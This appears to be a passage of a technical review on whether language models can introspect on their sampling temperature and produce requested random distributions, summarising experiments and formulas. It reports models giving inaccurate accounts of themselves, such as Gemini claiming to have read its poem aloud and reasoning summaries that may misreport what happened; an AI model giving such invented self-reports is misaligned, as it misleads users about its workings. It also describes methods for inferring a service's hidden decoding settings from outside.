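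A single report can sometimes match both a model's output probability and its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models answered directly, the probability of their most likely answer was close to how often that answer was right. After post-training, the two often differed, usually because the model was overconfident. They also differed when base models reasoned before answering school mathematics problems, but there the models were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even though many individual chains of reasoning ended in a different one. A model that reported its probability of giving that most common answer again would describe its own outputs accurately but greatly understate the chance that the answer was right.

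A model's output distribution is a better target than accuracy for testing whether the model can report its own probabilities, provided the experimenter fixes the prompt, the decoding settings and the rule for grouping answers in advance. Accuracy matters more when someone is deciding whether to rely on an answer, and a model could reasonably give both figures.

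## Reporting the sampling temperature

Temperature is in some ways the easiest of these quantities to score. The experimenter sets it, and so does not have to estimate the true value by repeated sampling or decide which wordings count as the same answer. But the value never enters the network, so a model that has not been told its temperature can only guess it or infer it from the text.

### What Gemini replied

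Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0, an older Google model, the question in late 2024. Its temperature ranged from 0 to 2 and defaulted to 1, and they used 0.5 as the low setting and 1.5 as the high one. They wanted to clarify a concept rather than measure accuracy, so they published sample replies but no success rates.

The simplest prompt asked the model to estimate its sampling temperature. The model usually replied that it had none, although it acknowledged that "traditional language models" do. It sometimes took the question to be about body temperature. The model could truthfully have answered that it had no access to its sampling temperature, but it was wrong to deny having one.

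The next prompt told the model that it had a temperature setting and asked whether the setting was currently high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, the model said it had no direct access to the value, listed the typical signs of each setting, and concluded that its temperature was relatively low because its recent responses had been consistent and accurate. There were apparently no earlier responses to judge, so its only evidence was the reply it was writing. At 1.5, it again denied having a temperature, made ungrammatical remarks about "shadow parameters", and never gave an estimate.

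With the third prompt, the model had to write a short sentence about elephants, then a paragraph on whether that sentence suggested a high or low temperature, and finally the single word HIGH or LOW. At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered LOW, because the sentence was simple and factual. At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH.

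The paper's appendix has ten more replies at a temperature of 1.5, of which eight end in HIGH and two in LOW. Comșa and Shanahan included the two errors on purpose, so these replies can't be used to estimate a success rate. One error followed the sentence "All montane african elephants prefer the grassland ecobiome", which the model took as a sign of low temperature because it was short and simple. Some of the correct answers are no better reasoned. In one, the model described its wording as "somewhat unambiguous" but still answered HIGH. In several others, the reflection had turned into gibberish before the final word, which gave the model far more evidence of high temperature than the elephant sentence alone.

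The software also draws the final word at the temperature the model is trying to judge. Suppose a model gives the correct word a probability of 0.9 at T = 1. The software would draw that word 99% of the time at T = 0.5, but only 81% of the time at T = 1.5. Reports at high temperature therefore contain more random errors, even when the underlying judgement is equally good.

Comșa and Shanahan count the correct elephant replies as introspection under what they call a lightweight definition. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. Here the temperature affects the sentence, the model reasons about the sentence, and the reasoning leads to the answer. They contrast this with a case in which Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, claiming to have read the poem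 aloud several times. It had not, and they attribute the description to imitation of how people talk about writing.

### When the requested style decides the answer

The lightweight definition requires a causal link but does not specify how strong it must be. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable the link is when something other than temperature changes the sentence. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash because the Gemini models from the original paper were no longer available.

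They varied the wording of the elephant prompt to request a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or simply a sentence, each about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures known mainly from the game *World of Warcraft*). They ran each of the nine combinations three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for a total of 567 replies per model.

The models' answers depended largely on the requested style. All four models nearly always reported HIGH after writing a crazy sentence and LOW after writing a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature. The subject of the sentence mattered less, though three of the four models reported HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

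A careful judge of the temperature would take the prompt into account. A bizarre sentence is evidence of a high temperature if the user just asked for a sentence about elephants, but it is very weak evidence if the user asked for a crazy one, because the model then gives bizarre words a high probability even at T = 1. The four models seem to have adjusted little or not at all for the prompt.

In a second study, Song and colleagues took the sentences generated at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. They showed each sentence to all four models, along with the requested style and subject, and asked whether it had been generated at a high or low temperature. This let them compare a model's report on its own sentence with the judgements of models that had only read it. The model that generated a sentence was no more accurate than the others, and none did better than chance.

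The comparison was not perfectly even, because the readers answered at T = 0 and the writers answered at the temperature under test, which adds random errors at high temperatures. The writers could also draw on their own reflections, though these may have been garbled when the temperature was high. Since neither group beat chance, the study can't show which is better at reading temperature from text. But the result counts against a private source of information, because a model that had one could have answered correctly whatever its sentence looked like.

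### GPT-4 and longer stories

An informal test by Lovre Pesut, described in a forum comment, had a more positive result. He had GPT-4 write stories at random temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5, then asked it to guess the temperature of each. He sampled every guess at T = 1, so the random errors in the guesses did not depend on the story's temperature. Over 200 stories, the correlation between the guesses and the true values was about 0.62. When stories were compared in pairs, GPT-4's guess was higher for the story with the higher temperature 73% of the time, counting ties as half. A constant guess would score 50%. For pairs whose temperatures were more than 0.3 apart, GPT-4's score rose to 83%.

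Pesut chose this range because GPT-4's stories below 0.5 were hard to tell apart, since they all closely resembled the one it wrote at temperature 0, and above 1.5 the text became incoherent so often and so quickly that the task was too easy.

Pesut's wide range of temperatures helped to produce the correlation. If the guesses had been just as noisy but the temperatures had all been between 0.9 and 1.1, the correlation would have been only about 0.16. The range can't explain why GPT-4 succeeded where Song and colleagues' models failed, because Song and colleagues' high and low temperatures were at least 1.0 apart, which should have made the task easier. The length of the text is a more likely explanation, because a story contains many more words than a sentence, and a request for any story gives the model more choice over them. Pesut also gave the same request every time, so a change in the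 requested style could not mislead the model.

Pesut did not test whether another reader could have done as well as GPT-4, though he had wanted to compare it with people. His result is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could infer something about temperature from a story, but it does not show that having written the story helped.

### How much text reveals the temperature

It is possible to calculate how much text an ideal judge would need. Suppose the judge knows the logits at every position, and write b for 1/T. By the softmax formula, the logarithm of the probability of drawing token x is b z_x − ln Σ_y exp(b z_y). Its slope, as b changes, is

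z_x − E_b[z],

where E_b[z] is the average logit of a token drawn at that temperature. The best-fitting b is the one at which these differences sum to zero over the whole text, so that the drawn tokens have the same total logit as one would expect. If the drawn tokens have lower logits than T = 1 predicts, the temperature was probably above 1.

At T = 1, the difference z_x − E_b[z] equals the entropy minus the surprise. This estimate therefore uses the same mismatch between surprise and entropy that G. and Lindsey pointed out. However, the entropy of later positions can itself drift when the software samples at low temperature.

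The slope changes with b at a rate equal to the variance of the logits under the sampling distribution. This variance is the information one token provides about b. The information adds up across tokens, and the standard error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total.

For a choice between two tokens whose logits differ by d, the variance is d² p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the likelier token. Take a 20-token sentence with two open choices, where d = 1, and 18 near-certain ones, where d = 9.2 and the likelier token has a probability of about 99.99%. At T = 1, the information is

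2 × 0.197 + 18 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.55,

and the standard error is 1 / √0.55, or about 1.35. In terms of b, a temperature of 0.5 is 2 and a temperature of 1.5 is 0.67, so the two are only 1.33 apart. The typical error is as large as the difference between the two settings.

This standard error is only a rough guide for a text this short, but the example is simple enough to work out exactly. The best rule is to answer 0.5 if the likelier token came up at all 20 positions, and 1.5 otherwise. That rule is correct for 78% of sentences written at T = 0.5 and 58% of those written at T = 1.5, or 68% overall. Even a judge who knew the logits exactly would often be wrong about a single sentence, and a model that relies on its impression of the style should do worse.

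Longer text allows a more precise estimate. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of the distance between the two settings takes about 330 tokens of the same kind of text. By the same standard, telling 0.9 from 1.1 takes about 14,000 tokens. A temperature reported to one decimal place after a paragraph or two is therefore far more precise than the text can support, unless most of its words had plausible alternatives.

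High temperatures can be much easier to detect than this two-token example implies, because a real vocabulary has a long tail of unlikely tokens. If there is one leading token and 50,000 others with logits 15 lower, the tail has a combined probability of 1.5% at T = 1, 16% at T = 1.2 and 69% at T = 1.5, where most of the sampled tokens would be junk. This could explain why Pesut's stories became incoherent so suddenly. Top-k sampling with a small k would remove nearly all of the tail, making the temperature hard to judge again.

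In *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, Mikhaylovskiy (2026) applied this kind of estimate to real models with up to 14 billion parameters. He generated ten 200-token texts at each temperature in a series from almost 0 to 2.4, without top-k or top-p sampling, and then solved for the temperature at which the observed and expected logits agree. When he used the logits of the model that wrote the text, the estimates were close to the true settings for most models, except at the two extremes. At low temperatures, different settings produce the same text, so the method cannot distinguish them. He had no explanation for the errors at high temperatures.

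The results varied much more when Mikhaylovskiy used one model's logits to estimate another's temperature. Estimates were good when both models were Qwen models, but consistently too high for some other pairs. He attributes the overestimates to the narrow distributions of post-trained models, especially those trained to reason. A narrow distribution gives ordinary word choices a low probability, so a high temperature seems to explain them best. For some pairs, such as a small Gemma model used to estimate a larger Qwen model's temperature, the estimates had little or no relation to the true temperature.

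The method also assigns temperatures to human-written text, which has no sampling temperature. When a Qwen base model supplied the logits, jokes averaged 1.10 and Python code 0.92. The estimate depends on how predictable the text is to that model, so it can reflect the type of text as well as any actual temperature setting. The models that Song and colleagues tested confused the two more crudely when they took a crazy sentence as a sign of high temperature.

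These calculations require exact logits and a program to add them up. A model judging its own story would have to recover approximate logits at hundreds of positions, from its stored states or by recomputing them, and combine them before it answered. Nothing in GPT-4's or Gemini's replies suggests that they did this. When Gemini explained its estimates, it cited style.

### Inferring the settings from outside

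An outsider who can send the same prompt thousands of times has a much easier task than a model that sees one draw at each position. Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, showed how to calculate the temperature from two tokens. If the model gives them probabilities p₁ and p₂ at T = 1, and the service produces them with frequencies f₁ and f₂, then

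T = ln(p₁ / p₂) / ln(f₁ / f₂).

In the lunch example the logits of "soup" and "rice" differ by 1, so ln(p₁ / p₂) is 1. If repeated sampling produces "soup" 7.4 times as often as "rice", ln(f₁ / f₂) is 2 and the temperature is 0.5. Top-k and top-p don't affect the result as long as neither removes either token, because rescaling the remaining probabilities multiplies both frequencies by the same factor.

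With GPT-2, 1,000 repetitions were too few for a good estimate, but 10,000 usually gave one within about 0.01 of the true temperature. The estimates varied by about 0.015 from run to run, slightly less than the 0.02 that the information formula predicts for 10,000 draws at a logit gap of 1. The method needs the model's probabilities for the two tokens, or a good approximation of them, and many services no longer provide these probabilities.

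Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, estimated the cut-offs by counting the different answers a model gave. They used prompts with a limited set of likely one-word answers, such as the months. If a model should produce all of them but some never appear, a cut-off has probably removed the least likely ones. The cut-off is probably top-k if the number of different answers is the same for every prompt, and top-p if it varies.

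For ChatGPT, four prompts gave estimates of p between 0.74 and 0.86, with an average of 0.81. Ippolito and colleagues could not check these estimates against the real setting. Some answers might also have been missing for a reason other than a cut-off. When asked to roll a twenty-sided die, ChatGPT only ever gave 14 of the 20 numbers, and it could have done the same without a cut-off if it gave the other six almost no probability.

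Later work has tried to detect changes in the settings as well as find their exact values. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares responses from different settings with responses from a default of T = 0.5 and no top-p cut-off. On two open-weight models, its rank-based test detected changes in temperature and top-p more reliably than two standard statistical tests.

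A model with the right tools could use these methods on itself. Comșa and Shanahan suggest a similar method for uncertainty, in which a model generates several hidden answers and measures how much they agree. A model that sampled its own replies 10,000 times could report its temperature very accurately, but so could anyone else with the same access.

### When the setting is not the true temperature

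The temperature set in a request may not describe how a service behaves. Even at a temperature of 0, commercial services often give different replies to the same prompt, mainly because of the batch-dependent rounding errors mentioned earlier. When the top two tokens have nearly equal logits, a tiny error can change which one is selected, and the rest of the reply then follows from that token.

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, express this variation as the temperature that would produce a similar amount in a perfectly stable system. They asked GPT-4.1 nano 200 questions 100 times each at temperature 0 and recorded the share of identical replies to each question. They then ran two small reference models on their own hardware and looked for the temperature at which each varied by about the same amount.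 The results were 0.05 and 0.10, for an average of 0.075. In smaller tests, the averages were 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015 for Grok 3 mini and 0 for Claude Sonnet 4.

These figures are rough, as the twofold difference between the reference models shows, but temperatures this low affect the output only when the top tokens have nearly equal logits. At T = 0.05, a token whose logit is 0.1 below the top one would still be sampled 12% of the time. With a gap of 1, it would be sampled about twice in a billion draws. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much the probabilities themselves vary and found a similar pattern, with negligible variation in probabilities near 0 or 1 and much more in those between 0.2 and 0.8. If a user sets the temperature to 0 and the model says that its output is deterministic, the model is right about the setting, but the output may still vary.

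Sometimes the setting has no effect. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that 33 of the 205 models in its catalogue offered no control over temperature. Most of them, including OpenAI's o-series, reject the setting, but a few accept and ignore it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on a graduate economics exam, sent requests to OpenAI's reasoning models through an intermediary service that accepted the setting even though it had no effect. An experimenter who set such a model to 1.5 and asked it for its temperature would score the answer against a value that never applied.

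### What would count as introspection

Song and colleagues object to the lightweight definition with an analogy. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then shows them the thermometer when they wake up. If the person reads it and says they have a fever, the report is accurate and causally linked to the state of their body. It meets the lightweight definition, but few people would call it introspection, because anyone in the room could have read the same thermometer.

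They propose a stricter definition, under which introspection is a process that gives a system information about its own internal states more reliably than any process that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The third party must have no special knowledge of the situation. The process need not be perfectly reliable, and slow hardware makes no difference because the comparison is based on computation rather than time. They would also allow an exception for trivial low-level states, such as the value of a single neuron. They prefer the stricter definition because there is little to gain from asking a model about itself if its report is no better than an outside evaluator's.

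*Raising the Bar for LLM Introspection* (Kind, 2025) proposes a different requirement, that the report should not depend on the prompt. The models in Song and colleagues' first study do not meet this requirement, because asking them for a crazy sentence changed their answers.

The philosopher Daria Zakharova makes a more fundamental criticism in *Missing the Subject*. She argues that introspection takes time, so it requires a subject who persists throughout, and that a language model has no such subject. Separate computations, possibly on different machines, produce the successive turns of a conversation, and she does not think a written record is enough to connect them. Even if she is right, a correct report of the temperature would be just as useful to a user, because her objection concerns who makes the report.

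Zakharova's second objection is about the evidence the model uses. Someone who feels hungry may be wrong about the feeling, but cannot sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is someone else. A model that infers its temperature from text can be wrong about whose temperature it is inferring, which Zakharova sums up as "Someone is hot but is it me?" If an experimenter prefilled the model's turn with another model's garbled text, the model might well report that its own temperature was high. She compares the elephant task to asking someone to judge, from a paragraph they wrote earlier, whether they had been anxious at the time. They might be right, but any other reader could reach the same conclusion in the same way.

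Zakharova also argues that the lightweight account counts too much as introspection. A network of thermostats monitors its own state, adjusts the heating and sends reports to the owner's phone, yet nobody thinks that it introspects. Comșa and Shanahan could reply that they deliberately chose a modest definition, and that it still excludes Gemini's invented account of writing a poem. But their definition doesn't distinguish a model with special knowledge of itself from one that is merely good at interpreting text.

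A model that made good use of its stored states could in principle meet the stricter definition, even though the temperature value never enters the network. Judging the temperature well requires the logits, which the model has already computed. An outsider could run the same model over the text again, but this would take extra computation, and Mikhaylovskiy's results show that an outsider using a different model's logits can do much worse. Song and colleagues say larger or better models might be able to introspect, partly because models trained to predict their own behaviour have shown some advantage over other models. Their test used single sentences, which are probably too short to show an advantage in reading temperature. Pesut used longer stories but had no outside judge to compare with GPT-4.

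## Producing random choices on request

A model that can't read its temperature may still have learned that software draws its tokens at random. Asking it to flip a coin tests whether it can use that fact. The network itself adds no randomness, so to flip a fair coin in one word, the model has to give "heads" and "tails" equal logits and leave the choice to the sampler.

### What a coin flip requires

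Equal logits give an even split at any temperature above 0, but when the logits are unequal, the split depends on the temperature. Suppose a model gives "heads" a probability of 0.6 and "tails" 0.4 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the software in effect squares both numbers and rescales them, so heads comes up with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. At T = 0 heads comes up every time.

A model asked to simulate a 70/30 coin flip needs to know its temperature, because temperature changes how often each answer is sampled. At T = 1 it should give the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but at T = 0.5 it should give them about 0.6 and 0.4, which the sampler will sharpen to 0.7 and 0.3. At T = 0 the sampler always picks the most likely answer, so no logits can produce a 70/30 split. Cut-offs can also make a request impossible. With top-k set to 20, a model that answers with a single letter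 can't choose evenly among all 26, because only the 20 most likely tokens can be sampled.

For longer answers, a model must get the probabilities right at several steps. To choose uniformly from 1 to 100, a model that writes numbers digit by digit should start with "1" 12% of the time, because twelve of the numbers begin with 1, and with each other nonzero digit 11% of the time. After writing "1", it should stop one time in twelve, leaving 1 as the answer.

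### How far the samples miss

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked Gemini and Qwen3 models for one random value in each of 1,024 separate calls per target. The targets included uniform choices from a set, uniform numbers in an interval, and numbers from a Gaussian distribution (bell curve). Goodness-of-fit tests gave the probability that a correct sampler would miss the target by at least as much as the model did. For four models and three targets, that probability was never above 10⁻⁴¹. The models favoured particular values, such as 7 and 42, or a narrow part of the range.

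These tests show that the samples are wrong but not by how much. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) give a better idea of this in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked each of six models 200 times, at T = 1, for a random whole number from 1 to 100. The last row of the table shows roughly what a true random number generator would produce.

| Model | Favourite number | Share of answers | Different numbers given |
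|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |
| Random number generator | none | about 3% | about 87 |

GPT-5.4 did far better than the others, but still not well. It also missed a requested 70/30 split by only 7 percentage points in one run and 13 in another, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 always gave the more likely answer. Recent models evidently vary a lot in how badly they fail.

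Models may favour 7 and 42 because these numbers are famous, but some preferences depend on where an option appears in the prompt. When Gu and colleagues listed five actions as left, right, up, down and fire, the model tended to choose "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front, it tended to choose "left" and "right". In both cases it favoured options near the middle of the list.

Such biases matter when someone can exploit them. Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers on each request, and to give each server an equal chance so that an attacker could not predict the choice. An attacker who learns which server is inspected least and targets it would succeed 75% of the time against a perfectly even patrol, but 96.6% of the time against the best of the three models and 99.9% against the other two. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected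 server C in 70% of calls and B in 30%, and almost never inspected A or D.

Gu and colleagues varied the decoding settings, trying temperatures from 0 to 2 and a range of cut-offs, but the samples still failed every test. When they raised the temperature further, up to 10, the models increasingly failed to follow the answer format or gave absurdly large numbers.

Jang and colleagues' measurements show why raising the temperature helps so little. They asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A all 200 times, and A's logit was 14.75 higher than B's. A 70/30 split needs a gap of ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 17. OpenAI's limit is 2, and at that setting B would still come up only about six times in 10,000.

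Without instructions about probabilities, the gap was just 6.5, so the request for a 70/30 split made the output less random. When Jang and colleagues swapped the two probabilities, GPT-4o answered B every time. It apparently treated the request as a question about which option was more likely.

### What post-training does to the odds

Base models come much closer to an even spread than post-trained models. Gu and colleagues turned off the written reasoning of two post-trained models, asked for a random digit, and compared the probabilities of the first output token with those of the corresponding base models. OLMo 3 7B Think gave 69% of its probability to the digit 3, while its base model gave every digit between 5.7% and 13.6%. Their total variation distances from a uniform choice were 0.65 and 0.11, respectively. Qwen3-8B put 97% of its probability on two digits, while its base model's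 probabilities ranged from 5.0% to 13.5%.

In all 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models compared in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), the tuned model chose numbers less uniformly. Jang and colleagues tested the OLMo 2 family at successive stages of training and found that the average distance from five requested distributions rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after training on example conversations, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after training on tasks with checkable answers.

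Further training does not always make sampling worse. A Qwen2.5 model trained further on code, without instruction tuning, had a slightly lower error than its base model (0.17 against 0.20), while the instruction-tuned version had an error of 0.54. Jang and colleagues had given the base models three worked examples and the tuned models none, which could have exaggerated the difference. When they used the same prompt for both and varied only how much of the tuning they applied to the weights, the error still rose from 0.20 with no tuning to 0.46 with all of it.

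One likely cause is that post-training pushes models towards a single best guess, which also makes them overconfident. When each reply is rewarded on its own, a model that always says heads scores as well as one that says heads half the time and tails half the time.

### When reasoning settles the choice

Once a model's written reasoning contains "I'll pick 7", the logits for the options can no longer be equal when it gives its answer. The random draws that determined the choice happened earlier, when the model sampled the tokens leading to that sentence. A model that reasons first can still choose evenly, but only if its chains of reasoning lead to each option equally often. Gu and colleagues therefore measured the logits only with reasoning turned off.

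According to one reasoning summary that Gu and colleagues logged, Gemini 2.5 Flash had no physical random number generator and chose 7 as "random enough for this operation". According to a summary for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same task, the model's internal generator had produced a 3, but the model answered 8. The summary of another Pro run described rolling an imaginary ten-sided die. Gu and colleagues attribute mismatches such as the 3 and the 8 to overthinking, but the summaries may also misreport the models' reasoning.

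Both models' accounts of themselves are wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said that the network has no random number generator to consult, but the software around the network uses one at every token, and none of these passages mentions that. The replies can also misdescribe the result. Qwen3-8B gave 42 and called it a randomly generated sample, although it gave 42 every time when it answered without reasoning.

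Qwen3-14B came closer to a workable method when asked for a random letter. It proposed squaring a seed and taking the middle digits, an outdated way to generate pseudo-random numbers, then converting those digits to a letter. But it used 1234 as the seed. If it usually uses that seed and calculates correctly, it will usually produce the same letter.

Telling a model to follow a sampling procedure has the same problem. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between A, with probability 0.7, and B by writing down a random number between 0 and 1 and answering A if it was below 0.7. GPT-4o applied the rule correctly, but its number was between 0.23 and 0.65 in all 200 responses, so it always answered A.

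Longer reasoning does not reliably improve random choices either. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked models for explanations of up to 500 words before each coin flip. Longer explanations slightly improved Llama 3.1 70B's flips, but had no consistent effect on those of GPT-4.1 nano or Qwen2.5 72B and sometimes made them worse.

### Earlier answers and supplied seeds

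One remedy is to show the model its earlier samples. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a reasonably even spread of digits when Gu and colleagues listed all its previous draws in the prompt. A model can do this without randomness by choosing digits that have come up too rarely, and Gemini showed signs of doing so, since it tended to avoid digits it had just used. When the prompt contained only the latest draw, it mostly alternated between low digits and 7. Even the full history did not produce correct samples from a Gaussian, and Qwen3-32B struggled with digits too.

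Asking for many samples in one reply has similar weaknesses. Some of Gemini's batches repeated a pattern every ten digits. *Failure to Mix* (2025) considered requesting a batch, shuffling it, and keeping one answer. The overall average was close to the target, but the batches still differed statistically from independent draws.

A model can also call a program to make the choice. In tests by Gu and colleagues, models wrote correct Python code to pick a random digit, but the result was always the same, apparently because the environment that ran the code started from the same seed each time. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 models sometimes ignored the instruction.

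The most reliable approach in Gu and colleagues' tests was to put a fresh random number in the prompt and let the model convert it into a choice. For example, they gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.639 and a list of seven colours. The model multiplied the number by 7, rounded down to 4 and, counting from zero, chose purple, the fifth colour. For a Gaussian, the model found the value on the bell curve with the given fraction of the probability below it. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed for the Gaussian. The models can therefore do the arithmetic of sampling, but the bias returned when Gu and colleagues asked them to invent the random number themselves.

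### Making a seed from text

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) gets round this by asking for a much longer seed. The model is told to write a complex random string first, then calculate its choice from the whole string. A common method was to add up the characters' numerical codes, divide the total and use the remainder. If the string is "k7Q", the codes are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. For a fair coin, the model divides by 2, gets a remainder of 1 and chooses tails. For a coin with a 30% chance of heads, it can divide by 10 and choose heads if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2. Here the remainder is 3, so it chooses tails again.

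The string doesn't have to be perfectly random. Suppose each character's code is even with probability 0.7, independently of the others. After n characters, the probability that the sum is even is

½ + ½ × 0.4ⁿ,

or 0.70 for one character, 0.505 for five and 0.50005 for ten. Characters in a real string depend on one another, but Misaki and Akiba prove a similar result for dependent characters when a suitable randomly chosen hash function replaces the sum.

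The model does not need to know its temperature to use this method. The sampler can add randomness at each character, and the calculation evens out the bias. The temperature only has to be high enough for the strings to vary. At T = 0, identical prompts would give identical strings and therefore identical choices.

Misaki and Akiba tested five models on two tasks, with ten sets of 100 choices per task. One task was a coin flip with a 30% chance of heads. In the other, one of nine options had a 36% chance and the rest had 8% each. The table gives the average total variation distance from the target, first with an ordinary prompt that asked for reasoning and then with the string.

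| Model | Coin, ordinary prompt | Coin, string | Nine options, ordinary prompt | Nine options, string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| o4-mini | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Random number generator | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

A distance of 0.30 on the coin means the model said "tails" every time. With the string, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B were about as close to the target as a real generator, whose error comes from having only 100 draws.

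The method depends on the model using the whole string. When QwQ-32B simulated fair coin flips, 947 of 1,000 strings began with the digit 7. This did not matter in most responses, but about 50 used only the first character. Of these, 45 had a string that began with 7, and 43 of those 45 ended in tails.

The string's length also matters. On the nine-option task, DeepSeek-R1's error was 0.45 with 8 characters, 0.14 with about 25 and 0.26 with about 140. The error probably rose for the longest strings because the model makes more mistakes in long sums. The high error with short strings may explain why the seeds in Gu and colleagues' test did not work, since a short number such as 1234 leaves little room for variety.

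Smaller models often can't carry out the procedure. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) found in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* that the procedure helped when a model reliably followed the steps, but that results varied greatly between models.

### Accepting and rejecting candidates

Xiao and colleagues adapted a statistical technique called rejection sampling. A program flips a fair coin, with sides labelled 0 and 1, and shows the result to the model, which decides whether to accept it. If the model rejects it, the program flips again. To get 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7, the model should accept every 0 and about 43% of the 1s. Out of 1,000 flips, it would keep about 500 zeros and 214 ones, and 214 / 714 is about 0.3.

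The procedure reduces errors even though accepting 43% of the 1s is itself a random choice. If the model accepts 53% of the 1s instead, the final share of 1s is 35%, so an error of ten percentage points shrinks to about five. The decisions about 0 need no randomness.

Xiao and colleagues tested 101 different probabilities. When asked directly, Llama 3.1 70B missed the target by about 20 percentage points on average. With their method, verbalized rejection sampling, it missed by about 6. The error also fell for the other three models they tested, though some of the improvement came from the program that flips the first coin.

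The wording of the task also helped. When Xiao and colleagues always offered a 1, so that the program added no randomness, and adjusted the stated probabilities to match, Llama's average error was still only about 12 points. Its explanations often contained the wrong acceptance probability, but instructions that corrected this calculation raised the error with a fixed 1 to 18 points. So the wording did not help by improving Llama's mathematics, and it remains unclear why it helped.

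### Ignorance of the sampler or lack of control

These failures have two possible explanations. The model may lack the information that software draws its tokens at random, and therefore try to make the choice itself. Or it may have this information but be unable to produce logits that match the requested probabilities.

The logged reasoning, in which the models use imaginary dice and internal generators as sources of randomness, supports the first explanation but doesn't prove that the models lack information about sampling. Gemini Pro 1.0 could describe the effects of temperature once Comșa and Shanahan told it that it had such a setting, so a model may be able to describe sampling in general without applying that information to the task. Xiao and colleagues' prompt also stated that the models had no access to a random number generator, which would make any model less likely to rely on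 the sampler.

To support the second explanation, researchers often point out that models can state odds they fail to produce. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) gives the example of a coin that the prompt says lands heads 70% of the time. This is weak evidence, because the model only has to repeat the figure. Xiao and colleagues provide better evidence that a model can recognize a distribution it can't produce. In their experiment, Llama 3.1 70B saw 100 flips and judged whether they came from a coin with a given bias. It was good at ruling out the wrong coins when a program had produced the flips, but the same test showed that flips the model had produced itself often did not match the requested bias.

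Differences between languages also point to a problem of control. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) asked for random whole numbers from −10 to 10. Kimi-K2.5 chose almost evenly when the prompt was in English, but its choices collapsed completely when the prompt was in Chinese. A lack of knowledge about its sampler probably doesn't explain this difference, since that knowledge is unlikely to depend on the language of the prompt.

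Jang and colleagues tested whether telling GPT-4o about its bias would reduce it. In one prompt, they showed the model its own skewed results and asked it to match the target. In another, they explained that models tend to collapse onto one answer. The average distance from the target was 0.52 without these prompts, 0.47 with the first and 0.52 with the second. This suggests that knowing about the bias isn't enough to correct it. But these prompts described the model's output, not how sampling works. A fairer test of whether ignorance causes the bias would explain that software will draw the next token at a stated temperature, and that the model should spread its probability across the options.

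Training can give models more control over their random choices. Baldelli and colleagues fine-tuned 12 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, to match requested mathematical distributions. One version of the training directly adjusted the next-token probabilities and took only 189 steps. On types of distribution not used in training, the typical error fell by a factor of two to four. The models also gave more varied answers to many ordinary requests, such as naming a random city, but several became worse at arithmetic.

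A base model can spread its probability over the digits by matching the frequencies in its training text, and a fine-tuned model can learn to do so because training rewards it. Neither requires information about the sampler, so the fairness of a model's coin flips is poor evidence of whether it has self-knowledge. Adapting to the temperature would be better evidence. Baldelli and colleagues trained and tested their models at T = 1. A model that has learned to produce a 70/30 split at that temperature will produce about 84/16 at T = 0.5 unless it can detect the change and adjust its probabilities.

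## Noticing tokens the model would not have chosen

The sampler chooses at random, so even a well-judged distribution sometimes produces unlikely tokens. In the lunch example, it draws "bread" about one time in eleven at T = 1. Someone else could also type "bread" into the model's turn as a prefill. Either way, the network receives the same input and has to continue from "bread", even though a different word was more likely.

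### Bad luck or interference

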